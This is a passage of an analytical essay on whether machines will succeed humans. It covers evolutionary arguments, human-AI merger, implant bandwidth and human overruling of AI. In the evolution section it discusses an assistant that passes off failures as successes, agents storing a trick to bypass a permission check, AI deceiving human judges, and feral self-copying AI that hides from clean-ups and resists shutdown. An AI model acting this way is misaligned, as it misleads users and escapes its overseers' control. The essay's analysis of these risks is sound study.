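A more serious objection is that institutions have reasons to look after people besides needing their work. Retired people in many democracies contribute little labour but have considerable political influence because they vote. The evidence from oil-rich countries is mixed. Many governments with large oil revenues and little need to tax their citizens are unaccountable to them, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong political institutions can outlast the economic dependence that helped to create them. But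 Norway's government, like every government that pays pensions, still needs people to staff its ministries, courts and army. No country has yet tested whether voters can keep control of a state that could run without them.

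## Does the theory of evolution support the prediction that machines will succeed us?

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition pushes institutions to hand work to machines, because institutions that refuse fall behind their rivals. Some writers regard this kind of competition as natural selection. If they are right, the theory of evolution could help predict which machines will spread, and perhaps whether those machines will displace us. Butler began this line of argument in 1863, when he wrote that people keep and copy the machines that serve them and let the rest die out.

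### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the features that affect survival and reproduction. None of these conditions requires genes, and Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that Darwin applied his theory to languages.

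Machines vary, and some kinds spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow and insecure, and Google's Chrome overtook it. Microsoft now builds its Edge browser on the same technology as Chrome, so much of Chrome's design has passed to a competitor. This is more like bacteria swapping genes than animals passing them to their young.

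Inheritance is the harder condition to meet, since machines do not give birth to other machines. In *Erewhon*, Butler's philosopher replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce. He counts the bee as part of that system and suggests that people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. He adds that even living things seldom produce their own kind directly. A butterfly, for example, lays an egg, which has to become a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. He admits that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system", but he expects great progress.

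Butler is right that a machine can have descendants without making them itself. A new watch resembles an old one because a watchmaker followed the old design, and that resemblance is enough to meet Lewontin's requirement for heredity. But a bee only carries clover's pollen, while the instructions for building clover are in the seed. The instructions for a watch are in the watchmaker's drawings, which he can change on purpose. The comparison with clover therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that machines evolve than to the claim that people merely serve them.

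An AI model is closer to a living thing, because anyone with its files can copy it exactly. But not everything a model does is heritable. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes two coding agents that find the same trick for getting around a permission check. One uses the trick once and keeps no record. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again. Only the stored trick can spread by selection, and a later model trained on the second agent's work may pick it up too.

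Machines therefore meet Lewontin's conditions, but so do dogs and songs. Under these conditions, some traits will spread at the expense of others. We can't know which ones without knowing what selects them.

### Clay, networks and a cool planet

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would eventually no longer need human help. He borrowed the idea of a *genetic takeover*, in which one carrier of inheritance displaces another, from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals, which pass on irregularities in their structure as they grow. Some crystals did better because they produced carbon compounds, and some of those compounds eventually copied themselves without the clay. Moravec thought human genes were now in the position of the clay. People pass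 on a great deal of culture through speech, books and computers, and he argued that this culture would depend on human bodies only until machines could maintain and improve themselves.

Moravec's biological precedent is a conjecture, since nobody has confirmed that life began in clay. It still usefully describes what succession would require, because the carbon compounds could displace the clay only when they no longer needed it. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* similarly argues that computers cannot succeed humans until they replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. Present computers are a long way from this because they still rely on people for electricity and chips. They can evolve without meeting this requirement, as clover does, but they could not take over in Moravec's sense.

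George Dyson, a historian of technology, looked for evolution in computer networks. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), a title he took from Butler, he suggests that programs spread and combine across connected computers with people's help, and that intelligence may arise in the network as a whole. He recounts how the mathematician Nils Barricelli filled part of an early computer's memory at Princeton in 1953 with numbers that copied themselves by simple rules. Some of the numbers formed groups that reproduced together, and parasites appeared.

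The ecologist Tom Ray later obtained richer results with Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs spread because they copied themselves faster, followed by parasites, which needed other programs to reproduce, and then hyper-parasites. Ray had not designed any of these. Tierra is good evidence for part of Dyson's case, that evolution can work inside a computer and produce exploitation without intelligence. It does not support his suggestion about intelligence, since nothing in Tierra came close to being intelligent.

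The American inventor Ray Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of evolution. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argues that each stage of evolution uses the products of the last one to create the next, so the stages arrive faster and faster. Cells took billions of years to produce brains, which then produced computers in far less time. This reasonably describes some famous milestones, though anyone who draws up such a list is likely to remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones. Lewontin's conditions do not imply any acceleration. Kurzweil has to derive it from the separate claim that better tools make it quicker to build still better tools, which is Engelbart's bootstrapping and has the same limits.

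James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life helps keep the Earth habitable, expected electronic life to surpass us but keep us alive. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicts beings that design themselves and think thousands of times faster than people. He argues that they will need a cool planet as much as we do, because an ocean world much hotter than about 50°C would be hostile even to electronics. Living things help cool the Earth by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, so electronic beings would have a reason to preserve them.

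By this reasoning, machines would have much more reason to preserve plankton and forests than to preserve people, who have recently been warming the planet. The argument also assumes that beings far more intelligent than us would find no easier way to stay cool, such as building a sunshade in space or moving to space themselves.

### Which assistant spreads?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that ordinary competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI system to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Similarly, male lions often kill cubs fathered by their rivals, and the habit persists because lions with it leave more offspring. In Hendrycks's main example,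 one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law undetected is profitable, and other companies will copy it.

A small calculation shows how such a trait could spread. Suppose companies use 1,000 copies of an AI assistant. In 900 of them the assistant is candid and admits when it has failed to solve a problem. The other 100 belong to a smooth version that passes off many of its failures as successes. The number of candid copies stays the same from month to month, a growth factor of 1, while the number of smooth copies grows by 20 per cent, a factor of 1.2. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the standard formula for such cases:

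new share = old share × growth factor / average growth factor.

The average factor at the start is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02, so after a month the smooth version's share is 0.1 × 1.2 / 1.02, or 11.8 per cent. It has about half the market after a year and about 90 per cent after two years, without any change or intent in either version.

Now suppose the candid version solves 80 of every 100 problems and the smooth version solves 76, but customers believe the smooth one solves 88. Over the two years, the average number solved falls from 79.6 to 76.4, while customers think their assistants have become much better. Selection here slightly reduces ability because it favours looking useful, a trait that Hendrycks lists among those likely to spread.

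Engineers can offset the effect of selection. The Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait, adds the change due to selection to the change that occurs as the trait passes from one generation to the next. In the first month, selection lowers the average by about 0.07 problems. If engineers improve both versions by 0.1, the average still rises. But when the two versions have equal shares, selection lowers the average by 0.18 a month, which is more than the engineers add, so the average falls. Whether selection is a dominant force, as Hendrycks fears, therefore depends on how fast engineers counteract it.

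The example also shows why selection alone does not produce Kurzweil's acceleration. The average growth factor rises fastest when the market is roughly evenly split. Once the smooth version has taken over, the average stops rising until somebody introduces a new variant. Selection also starts slowly when the better variant is rare. If only one copy in 1,000 had been smooth, that version would have needed more than three years to reach half the market. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that natural selection is likewise slow when the better-adapted lineage is rare. In its model, systems that pass on what they have learned can adapt faster, and systems that also design and choose their own variants can adapt faster still, provided they learn effectively. The paper warns that they may also move faster towards whatever a mistaken objective rewards.

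Harris studies AI systems that design their successors while people decide which of them get computing power. He shows that, without further assumptions, fitness (success in leaving descendants) need not increase, because an AI could design worse and worse successors. But if deceiving the human judges adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution favours both deception and ability. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. A count of solved problems would have saved the candid assistant, but it would not help with qualities that nobody knows how to count, and a system might learn to pass the test without doing the job. His model leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment they make to how people behave.

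### Breeding or wild evolution?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make them selfish. They argue that as long as people decide which systems to copy, AI is domesticated, and its traits depend on what the breeders want. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, for example, and a dog that bites its owner may be killed before it can breed. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

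The two assistants illustrate this. If inspectors withdraw 20 per cent of the smooth copies each month, the growth factor falls to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the smooth version slowly loses its share. Any monthly withdrawal rate above one-sixth would have the same effect. Competition can also improve safety if customers care about it. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete on their safety records under strict regulation. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am by exposing its poor security. They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people also breed fighting dogs, and armies might breed lethal machines.

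However, the smooth assistant spreads because its customers don't see its failures, whereas passengers can see a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich consider a related worry, that an intelligent AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply is fair against the worry about a scheming AI, but the smooth assistant just has a habit that its judges happen to reward, with no selfish aims to hide.

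In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*), they object to the comparison with dogs mainly because farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas companies breed AI for intelligence, which people use to keep control of everything else.

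Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that these now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. This shows that ability can grow without a drive to dominate. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board. Ability matters more in an agent with access to email, money and computers, which it could use to affect the people who run it.

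Müller and his colleagues also point out that many people now do the selecting. Where developers publish their models, anyone can copy and modify them, and some users will select for addictiveness or for skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, just as it was when thousands of medieval farmers each picked their own seed. He is right about the definition, but domestication doesn't make a model bred by criminals any less dangerous.

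He makes a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better versions become parents of new ones. Müller and his colleagues think such systems are moving towards an ecosystem. But people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants, so the system is still a tool when judged by who sets the goals.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because breeders can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters. Arithmetic supports their point about tests. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. With ten million uses a day, about ten such failures would occur daily.

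### Machines that go feral

*Getting Back to Nature* reviews cases of domesticated animals and plants that escaped and lived wild again, sometimes to people's great frustration. An AI system would similarly go feral if it copied itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous, because blind selection would then favour systems that resist being switched off.

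Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted, and others in which models exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves without permission. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. Exact copying would not start evolution either, because selection needs variation among the copies, which is why most computer viruses spread without evolving much. A feral AI that could rewrite itself could produce that variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a system has become able to evolve. Nobody has yet agreed on such criteria.

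Attempts to remove feral systems could make the survivors harder to catch, much as antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 copies are loose, and ten of them are unusually good at hiding and pass this ability on. A clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders. That leaves about 100 ordinary copies and five hiders, raising the hiders' share from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. If the survivors multiply and a second clean-up works equally well, the share rises to about 71 per cent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers therefore want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

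Boudry thinks feral AI is likely to appear at some point, but he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Defenders would have well-behaved AI to help them, and feral AI would have fewer places to hide than an ordinary virus because large models need expensive chips. The arms race could still go badly if feral systems improved much faster than the defences.

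Blind selection may matter less as machines become more capable. Boudry and Friederich expect highly intelligent machines to plan their own development instead of leaving it to trial and error. That weakens Hendrycks's argument about selfishness, but it does not mean that people would stay in charge. Machines that chose their own successors by their own standards would be much closer to succeeding us than machines that evolved blindly to please customers.

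### Evolution has no ladder

Butler placed machines after minerals, plants and animals, as if each kingdom were an advance on the last, and Kurzweil's stages follow a similar progression. Boudry and Friederich criticise older predictions of this kind for assuming that natural selection drives life towards greater perfection. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular place, which is sometimes the simpler organism. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without brains, and in Tierra the shorter programs did better. The theory of major transitions, which Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed in 1995, covers changes such as the origin of complex cells. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they used it to explain how complexity had built up in certain lineages, which does not establish a general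 law of ascent.

A defender of Kurzweil can reply that the evolution of machines does have a direction, because people pay for intelligence. That is true for now, and it is a better reason to expect more intelligent machines than any analogy with the history of life. But then customers set the direction, and they may also be able to push machines towards obedience, or stop paying for extra intelligence once a cheaper model does the job.

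### Does the better competitor displace the other?

Even a clearly superior newcomer need not displace what was there before. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* explains that in a major transition the more complex organisms come to live alongside the simpler ones rather than replacing them. Bacteria, for example, survived the arrival of animals, and each of us carries trillions of them. One population displaces another when both need the same limited resource and one can take it from the other.

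People and machines need some of the same things. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his colleagues argue that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources vital to our survival. Electricity and land are the obvious candidates. But this argument assumes that the system keeps multiplying and that nobody manages to limit it.

*Instrumental succession* emphasises that humans evolved with reproduction as the ultimate goal, while engineers built AI for other purposes. A machine might therefore have no urge to fill the world with copies of itself. Hendrycks would answer that it doesn't need that urge, since companies may make the copies. That could fill a country with data centres, but people would be choosing to build them and could, at least at first, stop.

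Our record with other mammals offers some support for the pessimists. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of mammals. People wanted farmland and meat and were better than other animals at getting them, and they reduced wild mammals to the remaining few per cent without setting out to do so. Gorillas have survived, but their future depends on human decisions, so a species can lose control of its fate without dying out. The mammals that have multiplied under human rule are mostly those that people eat, milk or shear. In 1863 Butler foresaw roughly the same position for humans under machines.

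## Could people and machines become a single thinking system?

Rivalry over electricity and land makes sense only if people and machines remain separate. Some writers expect them to combine, either across the whole of society or inside individual heads, and conclude that the choice between succession and extension is false. On this view, people and machines would be like the two halves of a brain, neither of which succeeds the other. But some parts of a single system can have much more control than others, so it would still matter who set the goals, who could continue alone and whose judgement was final.

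### A brain for the planet

In *World Brain* (1938), a collection of talks and essays, the English novelist H. G. Wells proposed a world encyclopaedia that a permanent staff would keep up to date and distribute on microfilm. He thought the world's experts together already knew enough to manage its affairs far better, but their knowledge was too scattered for any government to use. The encyclopaedia would extend its readers' thinking, as a library with very good librarians does, though its editors would have considerable power over what everyone else accepted as settled.

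The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected humanity to form something like a mind. *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, describes the *noosphere*, a layer of thought that human beings have spread over the Earth as earlier organisms spread a layer of life. He believed this layer was drawing together towards a final unity, and that people would become more fully themselves by joining it. He argued that union makes parts more distinct, and gave the cells of a body as an example. A nerve cell and a liver cell do differ far more than two amoebae, but only because each has specialised in serving the body, so the example gives little support to his claim that people would become more fully themselves.

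In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin defined a *metasystem transition* as the appearance of a new level of control over many copies of an older system. For example, a hundred people rowing their own boats form a new system when they row one galley together and somebody beats time. In Turchin's series of these transitions, control over movement gave animals simple reflexes, control over reflexes eventually gave them learning, and control over learned associations gave human beings thought.

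Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, believes humanity is going through such a transition now. Heylighen writes that the internet acts as a nervous system, and that the intelligence of the resulting "global brain" lies in the interactions among all people and computers rather than in any one of them. Turchin's definition requires control, however, and nobody controls the world. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) answers that markets can supply control without a controller. If frost kills the coffee crop in Brazil, the price rises, and a café owner in Oslo who has never heard of the frost orders fewer beans.

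This is real feedback using information that no single person has. But markets worked this way long before computers, so on this account the global brain is much older than the machines that are supposed to complete it. People also count in a market according to what they can spend, much as Butler measured them by the horsepower they could afford.

### What the mitochondrion gave up

In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in PNAS that people and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual", a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cell.

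One of those microbes lived inside the other, and its descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with most of their usable energy. Free-living bacteria of that kind typically have thousands of genes. A human mitochondrion has only 37, because the rest have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, which now directs most of what the mitochondrion does. The cell would die without its mitochondria, but this gives them no leverage, because they cannot choose to stop working. That weakens the hope that people will keep their influence because machines will always need them. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions did involve a loss of autonomy, but what happens with AI will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship.

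Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is more optimistic about mergers. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) he argues that mergers have driven much of the growth in life's complexity, and that AI belongs to a collective human intelligence because it learned from human culture. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues created a pool of short random programs. The computer repeatedly joined two of them, ran the pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. After millions of encounters, programs that copied themselves often appeared and spread, although nobody had written one or rewarded copying. The experiment is good evidence that reproduction can arise from combination. But it gives no reason to expect that the things combined will survive, since the successful programs spread by overwriting the others.

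Rainey has since said, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, that biologists would need to see combinations of people and AI vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection acted on the combination. It would not matter that people had made the AI. According to the Max Planck Society, Rainey thinks a lineage can produce a new component from within itself and later absorb it into a larger individual.

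Suppose there are two kinds of family, A and B, and two kinds of AI tutor, *a* and *b*. Families that use the matching tutor raise three children on average, and families that use the other raise two. Each kind of family averages 2.5 children across the two tutors, and each kind of tutor averages the same across the two families, so none has an advantage on its own. Selection could therefore favour only the combinations, and only if children inherited the tutor along with the kind of family, as they inherit their mother's mitochondria with the egg.

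Nobody has observed natural selection acting on pairings of people and AI. Most AI users share a handful of models, so their households differ very little in which AI they use. A company that replaces its model every six months would also use about fifty models in a human generation, so no pairing lasts long enough for selection to favour it. Rainey and Hochberg focus more on cultures, and Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, relays their suggestion that competition between cultures could turn into competition between hybrids of culture and AI. Cultures change faster than families, but there are few of them, and they borrow one another's tools so freely that it would be hard to tell which hybrid had left descendants.

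### How would anyone recognise a global mind?

Heylighen's global brain doesn't have to reproduce, so it needs a different test. Solving problems that no member could solve alone is not enough. An aircraft manufacturer does that when it builds an airliner, but few people think it has a mind. Self-correction is not enough either, because traffic can return to its old state without thinking. When a city widens a crowded road, new drivers often fill it until journeys take about as long as before, though none of the drivers wants this.

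A better test would compare two forecasters. One treats the world as a single agent with one set of aims, and the other treats it as billions of people and millions of organisations with conflicting aims. If the first forecaster regularly did better, we would have a good reason to believe in a global mind. At present she would do badly, since she would have trouble explaining why parts of the same agent fight wars against each other. She might do better with a single company whose AI agents shared all their records, so a collective mind could appear there long before it appeared in the world as a whole.

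Whether the human members would keep any say depends on whether the system needed their judgement and whether they could refuse to give it. Heylighen describes people and organisations as ever less capable of acting purely on their own, which makes refusal harder. The best reason why people ought to keep a say comes from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. Heylighen counts him among the forerunners of the global brain idea in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. Spencer compared society with a living body, but he noticed that feeling is concentrated in one part of a body, while in a society every member feels and the whole feels nothing. He concluded that society exists for the good of its members. His argument would be somewhat weaker if a global brain came to have feelings.

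### Cyborgs and amplified people

A merger inside one person might seem safer, since a person already has something like a single set of aims. The word *cyborg*, short for "cybernetic organism", comes from a 1960 article on space travel by Manfred Clynes, an engineer, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist. They proposed adapting astronauts to space instead of taking Earth's environment with them. For example, a sensor could detect radiation and make a small implanted pump release a protective drug. The feedback would run without the astronaut's attention, because someone who must constantly adjust equipment to stay alive becomes a slave to the machine. The astronaut would still do all the thinking and would have more time for it.

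In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence might come from a computer network and its users together, or from a link between person and computer so close that the user counted as superhuman. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building a mind from nothing, because it starts with a brain that already works. But he did not think it would necessarily be safer, because people descend from predators and evolved to treat competition as deadly. He admitted that a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human.

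In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil imagines connecting the brain's neurons to computers through microscopic robots in its blood vessels. Elon Musk, a founder of the implant company Neuralink, wants people to be "symbiotic with AI" for defensive reasons, and thinks fingers are much too slow for this. On Clark and Chalmers's view, a phone can already be part of someone's mind, so Musk's implant would differ from a phone mainly in speed.

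### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit more than a billion bits a second.

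Slow fingers do not seem to explain this. In blindfolded speedcubing, contestants study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. In one record attempt, the contestant studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of the possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second while his hands had little to do. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

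Implants have not yet reached that rate for language. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes one of the fastest typing implants. Speech implants are faster, and *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) gives average speeds for several. The table converts these speeds to bits as Zheng and Meister do for the typist, without subtracting anything for errors. The last line assumes that a language model writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial system, and that four tokens make three words.

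| Source of the words | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant, nearly two years of use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fastest of the other speech implants | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |
| Language model | 4,500 | 375 |

The Neuralink result dates from October 2026. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) gives its error rate as 5.8 per cent with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The result warrants some caution. iFeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that no peer-reviewed paper has appeared and that the company has not said what kind of task the participant performed. The output rate would have to double to match the narrator's. Musk promised that month that it would vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing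 within a few years.

The evidence about daily use is much better. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports on Casey Harrell, who can barely speak because of the nerve disease ALS. He used a speech implant for more than 3,800 hours, mostly at home, and rated 79 per cent of over 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct. The implant let him have conversations with his family again. He produced about 1.9 million words, which would take about 565 hours at his average of 56 words a minute. For roughly 85 per cent of the time, then, he was doing something else, presumably listening, moving the cursor or deciding what to say. Doubling the implant's speed would have saved him at most about 280 of the 3,800 hours.

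Cursor implants appear to do better. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's claim that one participant passed 10 bits a second within a week, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Such tests measure pointing. One correct click a second on a grid of about 1,000 squares counts as 10 bits a second, but the computer chooses the square, so the clicks don't convey anything the user wanted to say. The tests also vary, and *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only about 5 to 6 bits a second for an ordinary mouse.

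Suppose someone consults the language model in the table. She thinks for two minutes about what to ask, speaks a 50-word question in 20 seconds, waits 10 seconds for a 750-word answer and reads it in three minutes. The exchange takes 330 seconds. An implant that transmitted her question instantly would cut this to 310, a saving of 6 per cent. The implant would save more time if she typed slowly, but she could get most of that saving by speaking instead.

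### Could a better implant get round the limit?

One objection is that 10 bits a second is too low. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes estimates of 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, also puts speech near 40 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The higher figures for speech come largely from counting more bits per word. Counting the model's words the same way would raise its figure too, and it would still write 28 times as fast as the narrator speaks.

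The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. This is a good reason to want a fast link to a robotic leg, but it gives less support to Musk, because Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

A faster stream of thought might still exist undetected, since every measurement so far has relied on a body to report the result. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts this possibility but doubts that gains will keep pace with the hardware. He distinguishes the signals a device can record from what a person can recognise, confirm and mean. Paradromics, for example, advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second for its device, but the company obtained that figure before implanting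 the device long-term in a person, and it measures what the equipment can carry. More electrodes can still make decoding more accurate, which Harrell would welcome.

Software could also let each bit convey more. If a robot has detected that its owner is thirsty and has a beer beside him, two words are enough to make it lift the glass. A decoder that predicts whole sentences could let a user approve a paragraph with one mental click, though a phone can also predict sentences, without surgery. Jiang observes that an implant that reads more of the brain will also pick up words that the user is only considering, reading silently or deliberately holding back. The user therefore has to confirm the words he means, which limits the system to his speed. If it sends words without waiting for him, it will communicate faster, but the message may no longer be his.

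The best reply on Kurzweil's behalf is that an implant could work as part of the mind rather than send messages to it. The two halves of the brain exchange signals through some 200 million nerve fibres, and nobody experiences these signals as messages to be read. An artificial region connected as closely might contribute to a thought before the person was aware of having it, and so avoid the bottleneck that limits typing. Nobody knows how to build such a region. An adult brain would also have to learn to use it, whereas the two halves of a brain develop together from before birth.

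Even if the merger worked, it might not stay balanced. If the artificial part started with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubled every year while the brain stayed the same, the two would be about equal after ten years, and the artificial part would be about a thousand times larger after twenty. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part to predominate eventually and still regards the result as human. But if the brain can no longer check or overrule the artificial part, its position is close to that of a mitochondrion within a cell, and the machine has succeeded the person even though the two merged.

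### Moving the mind out of the brain

Moravec would remove the bottleneck by replacing the brain. In *Mind Children* he imagines a robot surgeon operating on an awake patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that behaves exactly like it. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the mind continues in a computer. If the computer ran a thousand times faster than the brain, the rate would rise from 10 bits a second to 10,000.

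The button can't show whether the patient feels different, because if the program copies the tissue exactly, he will say he feels no different either way. The philosopher John Searle described a possible case in which consciousness shrinks away during such an operation while the patient's voice keeps reporting that all is well. Chalmers thinks this very implausible, because the patient would be completely wrong about his own experience although nothing had gone wrong with his reasoning.

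Even if the program is conscious, it may not be the same person as the patient. Moravec holds that a person is a pattern, and that the pattern survives a change of material, as it already does when the body replaces its atoms. Critics usually object by imagining that the surgeon copies the brain without damaging it. The patient and the program would then remember the same childhood, but they could not both be the original patient, because there would be two of them and their memories would soon differ. The person with the original brain has the better claim. They conclude that the program was never the patient, and that destroying the brain, as the surgeon does in Moravec's version, doesn't change this.

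It is hard to say why replacing the neurons gradually should be safer than replacing them quickly, though it feels safer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At a thousand neurons a second, the replacement would take nearly three years, and at a million a second it would take a day. If the patient survives the slow operation but dies in the fast one, the outcome must change at some speed in between, and nothing in the procedure suggests what that speed is. Moravec can still say that the patient survives at any speed, and his critics can still say that the patient always dies.

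The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is having the right kind of psychological connection to somebody in the future, through memory, intention and character, rather than being identical with them. Two future people could both have this connection to us, even though neither would be strictly identical with us. Someone who accepts this argument could regard a computer full of transferred minds as a continuation of human thought. A critic could agree about everything the computer did and everything its occupants remembered, yet conclude that humanity had died out and left machines that believed they were human.

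## Do people working with AI still do better than AI alone?

People can think alongside machines without merging with them. Licklider expected people working with computers to do better intellectual work than computers alone, but only for an interim period. Experimenters can test whether this is still true by giving the same task to people, to AI systems and to people who use AI.

### Two measures of success

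Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly, a program diagnoses 90, and the doctor using the program diagnoses 85. The doctor gets ten more diagnoses right with the program than without it, but the program alone would have got five more right than the two together. Comparing the pair with the person alone shows whether the tool is useful to its user. For Licklider's interim, the comparison that matters is between the pair and whichever of the two does better alone.

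The second gain becomes harder to obtain as machines improve. Take a task with only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and let a radiologist overrule the machine whenever she likes. Each time she overrules a wrong answer she gains one correct case, and each time she overrules a right answer she loses one. If the machine is wrong in a fraction *q* of the cases she overrules, then

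average gain per overruled case = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

She therefore helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of those cases. If it is right 75 per cent of the time overall, she has to find cases where its errors are more than twice as common as usual. At 95 per cent they must be more than ten times as common, and at 99 per cent more than fifty times.

This means someone can be good at spotting a machine's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose a machine reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, and a radiologist overrules it on 40. The machine was wrong on 15 of those, whereas 40 scans picked at random would include only about two errors. But the radiologist also replaced 25 correct readings with wrong ones, so the number of correct readings falls to 940.

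The threshold changes if some mistakes matter more than others. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should overrule a verdict of "no tumour" whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 11. But an engineer can set the machine to apply the same rule. In tasks with more than two possible answers, the person overruling the machine may also replace one wrong answer with another, which does no harm. She then helps if she is right more often than the machine when they disagree.

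### Chess teams

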